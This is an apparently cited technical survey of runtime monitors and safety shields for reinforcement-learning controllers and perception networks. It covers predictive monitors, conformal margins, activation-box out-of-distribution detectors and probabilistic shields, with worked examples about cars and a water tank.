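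The proof doesn't cover the sensor readings or the braking figure, so a model monitor is still needed on a slippery road. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the controller monitor as a test on a state and an action, and the model monitor as a test on two successive states. Mitsch and Platzer add a *prediction monitor*, which checks whether the chosen action would stay safe until the next decision under every disturbance up to a stated size. They point out that no monitor could guarantee safety if reality could differ from the model by any amount.

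A failed test shows only that the proof doesn't cover the action, not that the action is dangerous. With a conservative envelope, many harmless actions will fail.

### Predicting violations from past runs

ModelPlex needs a verified model of the system, which engineers often don't have. A *predictive monitor* can instead learn from recorded runs which situations tend to end in a violation.

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) is such a monitor for reinforcement-learning agents. It reads the agent's *Q-values*, which estimate how much future reward each available action would bring. It rounds these values into buckets and treats two states as the same if each action's Q-value falls into the same bucket in both. In a simulated highway task, this reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 groups. During each run, SMARLA lists the groups the agent has visited. A random forest,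 which averages the outputs of many decision trees, uses this list to estimate the probability that the run will end in a violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of that probability's 95 per cent confidence interval reaches 50 per cent.

Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the forest on 2,200 to 4,000 runs per task and tested it on 1,000 new ones. In Cart-Pole the agent balances a pole on a cart, in Mountain-Car it drives a weak car out of a valley, and in the highway task it has to avoid other vehicles.

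| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms (share of safe runs) | Average share of run left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 (1%) | 71% |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 (0.2%) | 77% |
| Highway | 40 of 59 | 46 (4.8%) | 45% |

In the highway task, which is the closest to real driving, SMARLA missed almost a third of the collisions and raised more false alarms than correct ones. Zolfagharian and colleagues report a precision of about 96 per cent for this task, but that figure obscures the misses and false alarms because it is an average weighted towards safe runs, which were far more common. The warnings also came late, on average about three time steps before the collision and sometimes only one.

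SMARLA doesn't need access to the neural network's internals or training data, and it can work with any kind of input, but it handles only agents that compute Q-values and choose from a fixed list of actions. It also depends on the agent's own estimates, so it may miss a danger that leaves the Q-values looking normal. When an agent reaches a group that never appeared in the training runs, SMARLA ignores that group.

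### Adding a margin with a guarantee

SMARLA's confidence interval measures how much the trees disagree but doesn't limit how many violations the monitor may miss. *Conformal prediction* can provide such a limit for any predictor, even a poor one.

Suppose a neural network forecasts the car's robustness score for the next few seconds. Engineers collect 99 runs that the network did not train on and record how far each forecast exceeded the actual score. If they accept a 5 per cent chance that a new forecast's error will exceed their margin, they sort the 99 errors and set the margin to the 95th smallest. A new run brings the number of errors to 100. If that run is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest and therefore no larger than the margin.

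If the margin is 1.2 metres and the network forecasts a score of 1.5, the monitor does not need to raise an alarm, because the true score is at least 0.3 with 95 per cent probability. If the forecast is 1.0, it raises an alarm, even though the network forecasts no violation. A less accurate network would have a larger margin and cause more false alarms. The 95 per cent is an average over all runs, so if sharp bends are rare, the margin could be too small on most of them without breaking the guarantee.

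The argument depends on the 100 runs being *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint probability. Successive moments of a single drive aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, still found error rates close to the target on such data. A change in conditions, or *distribution shift*, is more serious. If all 99 earlier runs took place on dry roads and the car is now on ice, the forecasts may be much further off, and the true score can fall short by more than the margin far more often than 5 per cent of the time, with no sign of this in the calculation.

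### Monitoring in unfamiliar conditions

Lin and colleagues address this with *adaptive* conformal prediction, which keeps correcting the margin during operation. After each step, the monitor updates the error rate it uses to set the margin:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target rate − *e*),

where *e* is 1 if the last margin turned out to be too small and 0 otherwise. They used a target of 10 per cent and γ = 0.005. Each failure therefore lowers the rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.05. One failure cancels out nine successes, so in the long run the margin fails about one time in ten, whatever the conditions. In the short run the guarantee is weaker. With these settings, their formula promises that the margin is large enough at least 79.5 per cent of the time over 200 steps, and about 89 per cent over 2,000.

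A wider margin causes more false alarms, so the monitor also saves the cases where its forecasts were badly wrong. Engineers later use these cases to train additional forecasting networks, and the monitor selects the network that best fits the current situation.

Lin and colleagues tested this on two simulated cars. A one-tenth-scale racing car drove through corridors 1.5 metres wide using 21 laser range readings, and they removed up to five of the readings or added noise. The other car had learned to race with one other vehicle on the track and now faced up to five. In both tests the monitor looked five steps ahead. The table gives averages over ten trials for two of these changes:

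| Monitor | Collisions caught, five readings missing | Correct alarms, five readings missing | Collisions caught, up to five vehicles | Correct alarms, up to five vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a margin | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| Fixed conformal margin | 56% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive margin, extra networks | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

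The adaptive margin alone helped with the extra vehicles but caught no more collisions than the fixed margin when readings were missing. With missing readings, most of the improvement came from the extra networks, which also lengthened the average warning from 3.1 to 4.75 steps. But these networks need data from the new conditions, so a car meeting them for the first time has only the adaptive margin.

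Lin and colleagues also compared this approach with one that raises an alarm at any unfamiliar input. When they changed the gravity and the pole in the balancing task, the motion often looked very different from the training data while the robustness score stayed high. An unfamiliar situation therefore isn't necessarily dangerous, though detecting unfamiliar images can still help check a camera system.

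### When the monitor cannot see the whole state

In both of those experiments, the monitor was given the exact position of the car and of every obstacle. A real monitor has to estimate these positions from noisy and incomplete readings. Cairoli and colleagues compared a neural network that predicts violations directly from the readings with a pair of networks that first reconstruct the state and then predict violations. The pair tended to do better. On most of their six test systems, accuracy was above 99 per cent, and a second check flagged nearly all the wrong predictions.

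A *hidden Markov model* describes the uncertainty explicitly. It lists the states a system can be in, the probability of moving from each state to another, and the reading each state produces. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives the example of a car that can be on a dry road, on ice or off the road, with a sensor that reads "icy" in both of the last two states. After the readings "dry, icy", the probability that the car has left the road is 1 in 10. After "dry, icy, icy", it is 13/22, or 59 per cent, because the runs that produce those readings have a total probability of 22/40, and the ones that end off the road have a total probability of 13/40.

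If engineers want an alarm whenever the risk exceeds 25 per cent, the monitor only has to sound it after two "icy" readings in a row, for runs of up to three readings. This monitor is a small state machine that does no probability calculations while the car drives. Van der Maas and Junges generate such machines automatically. An algorithm proposes a machine, a checker searches for a sequence of readings that the machine classifies wrongly, and the algorithm uses any such sequence to improve the machine. The search is hard in general (coNP-complete), but their prototype produced monitors that are provably correct on 10^22 sequences, for models with thousands of states.

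That proof assumes that the probabilities in the model are right. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, replace each probability with a range learned from simulated runs. The range is narrow for common events and wide for rare ones, and the monitor reports the highest risk possible within those ranges. In a test where one robot had to avoid another, a monitor with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the traces, while the monitor with ranges almost never did. Using ranges takes more computing time, 20 milliseconds per estimate instead of 1.8 in a larger version of that test. The method also has trouble with large models. On an airport model with 10,760 states, none of the monitors they compared came close to the ideal risk estimates, and a version with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. When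 they withheld some of the state variables in a simple board game, even the monitor with ranges sometimes underestimated the risk.

If engineers know the largest error a sensor can make, they don't need probabilities. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second may accelerate only if the truck is at least 42.8 metres away. The car measures 44 metres, but the sensor may be off by up to 2 metres. The true distance is between 42 and 46 metres, so the monitor must not let the car accelerate. Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, use a monitor that tracks the set of states consistent with the readings so far and raises an alarm if any of them breaks the rule. As long as the sensor errors stay within their bounds, the monitor can't miss a violation.

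The description of that set grows with every reading, so the monitor regularly has to enclose the set in a simpler, slightly larger shape. The added states can cause false alarms. The best method for choosing the shape depends on the situation, so Krsmanović and colleagues trained small neural networks to pick a method at each step. On a simulated robot arm with five joints, with the monitor running on a Raspberry Pi, this led to significantly fewer false alarms than using one method throughout. A bad choice can cause a false alarm but not a missed violation, because every available method encloses the whole set.

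## Checking perception networks that have no written specification

A monitor can compare the car's stopping distance with the distance to the truck only if some component has already recognised the truck. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) explain why recognition is hard to check. If a robot with a laser scanner must not collide with a human, engineers can require its braking distance to be shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. With a camera, they would need a rule stating which combinations of pixels show a human. Nobody knows how to write that rule, so engineers train a neural network on labelled images instead. Those images are the closest thing to a specification, so engineers build the envelope from what the network did on them.

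The network's confidence is a poor guide to whether an object belongs to a class it learned, because a classifier has to pick one of those classes even when none of them fits. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) trained a network on three kinds of clothing and then gave it a fourth. The network tended to rule out one or two of the three classes completely, just as it did for clothing it had learned.

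### A box around normal activations

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor looks at the network's *activations*, the numbers that its neurons output while it processes an image. It relies on an assumption that activations in the last few layers are similar for images of the same class. Engineers build and use it in four steps:

1. They run the trained network on its training images and record one late layer's activations, keeping only images that the network classified correctly.
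2. Within each class, a clustering algorithm groups similar sets of activations.
3. For each group, they store the smallest and largest value of every neuron. These intervals form a box with one dimension per neuron.
4. In operation, the network classifies a new image, and the monitor warns if the activations fall outside every box for that class.

Suppose the car's network labels each image "truck" or "clear road", and the monitor watches two neurons. The network labelled these six training images "clear road". The activations are rounded from an example in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021).

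| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | What the image showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | Clear road |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | Clear road |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | Clear road |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | Clear road |
| E | 0.3 | 0.3 | Truck |
| F | 0.4 | 0.4 | Truck |

The method ignores E and F because the network got them wrong. A single box around the other four runs from 0.1 to 0.8 for neuron 1 and from 0.1 to 0.7 for neuron 2. Most of that box is empty, and it also contains E and F. Clustering instead produces two small boxes, one around A and B and one around C and D. If a new image gives activations of 0.6 and 0.6, the single box accepts it, but neither small box does.

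A warning means that no correctly classified training image of that class produced the same activations. An accepted image may also have activations unlike any of those seen in training, because a box can include regions where no training image fell. Engineers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms, but the monitor may then accept more unfamiliar images. In one test on handwritten digits, with five digits known and five unknown, enlarging the boxes by 9 per cent removed every false alarm.

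Each box stores only two numbers per neuron. On a laptop, the check took less than a millisecond per image, even when it monitored several layers. Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, a tighter shape that limits pairs of neurons together. Boxes in four layers caught more unknown digits than octagons in one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

### On/off patterns and recorded mistakes

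*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an earlier monitor that stores only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off. Every correctly classified training image adds its pattern to the list for its class. The monitor warns if a new pattern differs from every stored one in more than a chosen number of neurons.

The number of differences allowed has a large effect. In a test on handwritten digits, Cheng and colleagues' percentages work out to 119 network errors per 10,000 images. When the monitor allowed no differences, it flagged 766 images, including 82 of the errors. When it allowed two, it flagged 60, including 19 of the errors.

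On/off patterns discard the size of each activation. In the truck example, both neurons are above zero in all six images, so the patterns are identical. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) mentions the alternative of calling a neuron "on" when its activation exceeds its average. For images A to D, the averages are 0.45 and 0.4, so A and B become "off, off", while C and D become "on, on". This monitor warns about "on, off", a combination that the single box accepts.

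Both methods learn only from correct results. Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the mistakes, so E and F get a box from 0.3 to 0.4 in both dimensions. The monitor accepts an image that falls only in a box for correct results, answers "uncertain" if it falls in both kinds of box, and otherwise rejects it. The table shows how each monitor would treat four new images that the network labels "clear road":

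| Activations | One box | Two boxes | On/off, split at average | One box and a mistake box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.12 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0.35, 0.35 | Accept | Warn | Accept | Uncertain |
| 0.6, 0.6 | Accept | Warn | Accept | Accept |
| 0.75, 0.2 | Accept | Warn | Warn | Accept |

The mistake box changes the verdict only where it overlaps a box for correct results. Frequent "uncertain" verdicts mean that the boxes are too large or that the network doesn't separate the classes well. Two small boxes look best in this table, but very fine clustering can leave a box around a single training image, and almost no other image will fall inside it.

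The original on/off monitor also needed a lot of memory because it stored patterns in decision diagrams, which in practice can handle about 200 neurons. When Henzinger and colleagues tried it on a layer of 84 neurons, it ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), later researchers revived on/off patterns by dropping the diagrams and counting the differences directly.

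### What current monitors watch

Monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data are known as *out-of-distribution* monitors. They don't have to use activations. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, sort monitors for perception networks by what they watch:

| What the monitor watches | Example | Strength | Weakness |
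|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A second network tries to reconstruct the image, and a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar input | Catches obvious anomalies | Struggles with subtler problems, such as rare conditions |
| Internal activations | Boxes or on/off patterns | Gives more insight into the causes of errors | Often needs a lot of computation |
| Outputs | The network repeats its prediction with random neurons switched off, and the monitor measures how much the answers vary | Simple, with no access to the network's internals | The network can be confident and wrong |

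In their survey, Schotschneider and colleagues rate internal monitoring highest for unfamiliar inputs, errors on familiar inputs and deliberate attacks. The ratings reflect which problems the published methods address, not how the methods scored on a common test. They conclude that no single monitor covers every risk.

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency similarly distinguishes three targets, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes as the input, the output and the network's internal "situation representation". For the third, the paper proposes identifying the internal features the network relies on and discarding any prediction made without them.

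Internal monitoring can now take very little computation, but its accuracy remains a problem. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitor a network that finds road users in laser scans. The network missed at least one object in the area ahead in about 15 per cent of test frames. Their monitor reduces the activations of two layers to simple statistics, such as the mean and maximum, and a small second network examines these statistics over the last four frames. Each check takes the second network 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to collect the statistics.

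The monitor assigns a higher risk to a random frame with a missed object than to a random frame without one 70.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and a version of the monitor that takes only one frame as input achieves 68.6. To catch 95 per cent of the frames with missed objects, the monitor would also have to raise false alarms on 75.9 per cent of the other frames. The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, and the detector is confident about at least one of them. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend their monitor only as a supporting signal.

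### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that out-of-distribution monitors detect the wrong thing, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. For example, when they brightened test photographs, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7 to 80.4 per cent, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every error.

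Guérin and colleagues also used their knowledge of which images came from outside the training distribution to simulate a monitor that detects such images perfectly. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, this monitor typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones. They therefore argue that researchers should judge monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch. For box monitors, they confirmed that leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes helps slightly, raising the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent.

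Results in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) support the objection. The paper describes a monitor trained on images labelled by whether a detector had missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's activations with a representation of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a sign of danger. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in the test images. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three out-of-distribution monitors raised the figure only to between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent.

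The advantage was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as paintings, sketches and scenes in bad weather, which suggests that learning from past mistakes helps most when new mistakes resemble them. On average, the detector found 34.2 per cent of the people in the images the new monitor accepted, compared with 32.8 per cent for the best of the other three monitors.

Defenders of out-of-distribution monitors reply that each one is only one signal among several. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested such a combination on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the approach that the system is meant to handle. The second checks whether brightness and three other image properties are within their usual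 range in the training data. The third uses boxes around activations. The network made an error on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images. The last two columns below follow from the paper's figures:

| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) | Error rate in rejected images | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% | 20% |
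| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% | 20% |
| Boxes | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% | 18% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% | 18% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half the errors by rejecting 41 per cent of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. Only the boxes did much better than chance, but they missed four out of five errors.

The combination is more useful on damaged images. With a medium level of random noise, the network made errors on 60 per cent of images. The boxes caught errors on only 3.7 per cent of all images, while the image-property monitor rejected every image. But that monitor also rejected nearly all the images with heavy fog, and the network was still right on 71 per cent of those. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results to be used in safety-critical systems.

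### The written domain and the network's own limits

The position-and-angle monitor in that test checks part of the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. For a car, these might include the weather, the time of day and the type of road. In the runway test, the network's error rate was 22 per cent outside the permitted approach and 20 per cent inside it, so this part of the written domain was a poor predictor of where the network was reliable. Only 64 per cent of the original training images lay inside the domain, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training.

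In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that we should expect such mismatches. People describe a domain in terms that matter to them, such as fog and rain, while a network processes arrays of numbers. Conditions that are difficult for a human driver may not be difficult for the network, and vice versa. In one of their examples, a widely used detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. The aircraft's own shadow caused similar trouble for He and Schumann's runway system.

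Ryan and McDermid propose testing the trained network to find out where it is reliable, then designing monitors for the cases where it isn't. They are unsure how feasible this is. Engineers might also have to repeat the work each time they retrain the network.

In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) require an out-of-distribution monitor to accept an input only if it lies inside the written domain and the network is certain about it. Since the network's own confidence is unreliable, they suggest measuring certainty by making small random changes to the input and checking whether the prediction stays the same. Engineers can test the two requirements separately on sample data, but the sample must include conditions outside the domain. A manufacturer could collect such data by first selling the same sensors in a driver-assistance system, which people would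 use in all kinds of conditions.

An image monitor cannot check some written limits. Cheng and colleagues point out that such a monitor is unlikely to distinguish Munich from other German cities, so checking that a car drives itself only in Munich requires a position sensor.

Engineers can also derive the operating domain from recorded data instead of writing it by hand, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes. The method uses a fixed calculation to decide whether new conditions belong to the domain. It avoids neural out-of-distribution monitors because those would need a defined operating domain too.

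## Shields that block or replace unsafe actions

A shield checks each action against the envelope and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones before they take effect.

### Why a shield has to look ahead

The simplest enforcer steps in only when the next action is about to break the rule. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, note that enforcers for conventional software often work this way, but that this may be too late for a learning system. For example, a car may already be too close to a truck to stop, leaving the enforcer no safe action to substitute. The enforcer has to act while the car can still recover, so engineers need to work out in advance which states are recoverable.

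### Solving a game against the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues find these states by treating safety as a game between the system and its environment. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Once a second, a policy designed to save energy sets the inlet valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

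They build the shield in four steps:

1. Engineers write an *abstraction*, a simplified description of how the environment can respond. For the tank, it covers the water level and the possible flows, but not the heater. It may include behaviour that never occurs, but it must not leave out anything the real tank can do.
2. A program turns the specification into a state machine, which here records how long the valve has kept its setting, and combines it with the abstraction. The result is a game in which the environment picks the flows and the system picks the valve setting. The tank's game has 602 states.
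3. An algorithm computes the *winning states*, from which the system can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all states that satisfy the rule now, removes those from which the environment can force the system out of the remaining set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
4. In each winning state, the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

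Suppose the valve is open and the policy outputs the action "close" when the tank holds 3 litres. In the game, a tank with less than 1 litre counts as dry. In its first pass, the algorithm removes the state "1 litre, valve closed for one more second", because another litre may flow out. In its second pass, it removes "2 litres, valve closed for two more seconds", because this can lead to the first removed state. Closing the valve at 3 litres can lead to the second, so the shield blocks it. At 4 litres the shield allows it, because at least 1 litre will remain after three seconds, and the valve can then open and let in at least as much water as flows out.

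The same reasoning gives the upper limits. Opening the valve can add 6 litres in three seconds, so the shield blocks this above 93 litres. Once the valve has kept its setting for three seconds, the limits are:

| Valve now | May stay as it is | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | At 2 litres or more | At 93 litres or less |
| Open | At 97 litres or less | At 4 litres or more |

If nobody draws any water, closing the valve at 3 litres does no harm. The shield blocks it anyway because the abstraction includes the possibility that water flows out. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action would create a risk that no later choice could remove.

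The abstraction can leave out a great deal. In another experiment, a simulated car drove around a block and had to avoid the walls. Its shield used only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and computing the shield took two seconds.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

An *action-list shield* gives the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses. A *corrective shield* lets the policy choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. Suppose a tank holds 3 litres, its valve is open, and closing the valve would be unsafe. An action-list shield would offer only "stay open", while a corrective shield would change "close" to "stay open". The two also affect training differently.

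Engineers can add a corrective shield to a finished policy without changing the policy. They can also use one during training without access to the network's internals. Alshiekh and colleagues did this with a network learning to play the submarine game *Seaquest* from screen images. The shield made the submarine surface before it ran out of oxygen, and the network's scores did not change.

When several safe actions are available, a corrective shield must choose between them. The basic version always uses the same arbitrary replacement in a given state, so in a car it might replace an unsafe slight left turn with a sharp right turn. If the policy ranks actions by preference, the shield can instead use the first safe one in the ranking.

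A throttle has too many settings to list, so for continuous controls like this, a shield can use *projection*, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Suppose the car is on the wet road, 42.4 metres from the truck and moving at 20 metres per second. The earlier formula for acceleration gives a highest safe value of about 0.98 metres per second squared. The shield would replace a policy command of 2 with 0.98 and leave a command of 0.5 unchanged.

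When a shield corrects both steering and braking, it has to solve a small optimisation problem in every control period to find the nearest safe command. Engineers have to decide how many degrees of steering count as much as one metre per second squared of braking, because this determines which safe command is nearest.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that robots need safety rules that cover continuous states and actions. However, Könighofer and colleagues point out that computing the least restrictive shield for such systems is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do it in every case. Engineers therefore simplify the physics or accept a more restrictive shield. For example, one method that Könighofer and colleagues survey uses only affine barrier functions, whose graphs are flat. These are easy to compute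 but overly conservative.

### Accepting a small risk

A shield that rules out every violation may block almost every action. If there is always a tiny chance that a pedestrian will step into the road, for example, the shield would have to keep a car parked. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore allow a small probability of violation. Their example is a self-driving taxi with a limit of 0.5 per cent on the probability of a collision.

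The environment model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which gives the probability of each next state after each action. For each action, a program called a model checker computes the risk of a violation if the system takes that action and then always chooses the safest action available.

The shield then compares these risks with a threshold. An absolute threshold θ allows an action if its risk is at most θ. Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold δ, between 0 and 1, which allows an action if

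δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action).

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk. With δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. Suppose the model checker computes these collision risks:

| Road | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.6% |
| Crowded | 1% | 1.8% | 6% |

On the quiet road, an absolute threshold of 0.5 per cent and a relative threshold of 0.5 both allow the car to brake or hold its speed. On the crowded road, the relative threshold still allows both actions, but the absolute one allows neither. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles this case by allowing the safest action and any others whose risk is nearly as low. A relative threshold is too strict when the safest action carries no risk, because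 any δ above zero then blocks every action that carries any.

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the whole run

Both thresholds rely on the assumption that the policy will behave as safely as possible after the current action, but nothing forces it to. Suppose overtaking carries a 1 per cent risk of collision and the car could drive without risk afterwards. A shield with an absolute threshold of 1 per cent allows the manoeuvre. A minute later it allows another, because it measures only the risk from that moment on. After 100 such manoeuvres, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

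Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They consider computing each action's risk assuming that all later choices are the worst possible. This would give a real guarantee, but it might block every action in some states. Some newer shields still limit only the risk from the current step. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines an action as safe if it meets the threshold "when ignoring past risk".

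In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study shields that limit the risk over a whole run. Ideally, such a shield would keep every policy within the limit and never interfere with a policy that already respects it. The game-based shield does both when the limit is zero. They prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, there are systems for which no shield can do both.

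Their proof uses a five-state example in which a police officer at a junction sends the car left or right with equal probability. Each road has a safe lane and a lane that always ends in a crash, and the limit on crashes is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal lane on only one road, whether left or right, crashes half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both roads always crashes.

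Suppose the car goes left and the policy chooses the fatal lane. The shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. Blocking the action interferes with the policy that is dangerous only on the left. If the shield allows it, it has to block the fatal lane on the right, which interferes with the policy that is dangerous only there.

A shield therefore has to assume something about how the policy would have acted in situations that did not arise. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic* shield, which assumes the policy would have acted as safely as possible, and a *pessimistic* shield, which assumes the worst. In one of their examples, a system passes through three stages, and the limit on its total risk of failure is 20 per cent. In each of the first two stages, the system can choose between no risk and a 10 per cent risk. The last stage has an unavoidable 10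 per cent risk. Depending on the system's choices, the total risk is between 10 and 27.1 per cent.

A policy tosses a coin to decide whether to take the risk in the first stage. If it acts as safely as possible afterwards, its total risk is 14.5 per cent, which is within the limit, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss. If it takes every later risk, the total is 23.05 per cent, which is over the limit, so the pessimistic shield blocks the coin toss. The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that stays within the limit, but it can let other policies exceed it. The pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the limit, but in experiments it allowed only the actions that a zero-risk shield would have allowed.

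### Building a less restrictive shield from a log

Heck and colleagues also look for shields between these extremes. They call a shield *saturated* if it keeps every policy within the limit and could not allow any further policy without losing that guarantee. At the junction, one saturated shield allows the fatal lane only on the left, and another only on the right. They prove that a saturated shield always exists but have no algorithm that computes one directly.

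Their method instead approaches a saturated shield gradually. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of a policy's proposed decisions. It adds a decision to the allowed set only if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow still stays within the risk limit. The order of the log matters because accepting one risky decision early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful one later.

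The shield can also learn from decisions made during operation, but it must update only after a run ends. If it updated during a run, it could allow the fatal lane on whichever road the car took, and the policy that always crashes would pass.

The table shows three of their tests, all with a policy that maximised reward and ignored safety. The step-by-step shield limits how much riskier each action may be than the safest one. Each cell gives the risk of a violation over a whole run, and the shield columns also give the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed.

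| Task and limit | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Step-by-step shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, allows 77% | 47.9%, allows all | 5.0%, allows 85% |
| Drone delivery (1,859 states), 20% | 24.0% | 0%, allows 21% | 24.0%, allows all | 20.0%, allows 66% |
| Drone delivery (87,000 states), 20% | 91.2% | 0%, allows 16% | 13.9%, allows 92% | 20.0%, allows 74% |

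The step-by-step shield did nothing in the first two tests. In the third, it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the shield built from a log, but it had no guarantee of doing so. The shields built from logs usually needed about 40,000 decisions to approach their final permissiveness. They ran more than a thousand checks per second in the speed tests, which is fast enough for many uses. Their guarantee holds only if every probability in the model is known exactly.

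### Risk budgets and uncertain probabilities

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the risk of a run by giving the policy a *risk budget*. With each action, the policy also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget. No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it.

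Suppose the car has a risk budget of 2 per cent. Its next action leads to a clear road with 90 per cent probability and to an icy bend with 10 per cent probability. Even with the best possible driving, the bend carries a 5 per cent risk. If the policy assigns 5 per cent to the bend, it uses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points of the budget. That leaves 1.5 points, so the policy can assign up to 1.5 / 0.9, or about 1.67 per cent, to the clear road.

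A budget solves the problem at the junction because the policy has to set the risk for both roads before the police officer sends the car down one of them. It could assign all the risk to the left road or divide it, but it can't assign 100 per cent to both. The disadvantage is that the policy, or a rule of thumb added to it, has to supply these amounts with every action, whereas a shield that only corrects actions doesn't need them.

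This method also assumes that engineers know the probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each probability with a range and apply the budget to the worst values in those ranges. They estimate the ranges by trying each action many times in a simulator. The next table applies this to the icy bend, using a 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of reaching it:

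| Evidence about the bend | Highest plausible probability | Largest budget for the clear road |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability known | 10% | 1.67% |
| Reached in 1,000 of 10,000 trials | 10.6% | 1.64% |
| Reached in 10 of 100 trials | 17.6% | 1.36% |
| Reached in 1 of 10 trials | 44.5% | None, so the shield blocks the action |

In a full model, each range needs a higher confidence level than this, because the chances of error add up across all the probabilities. Trials also can't prove that a transition is impossible, so engineers have to know which transitions are possible, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

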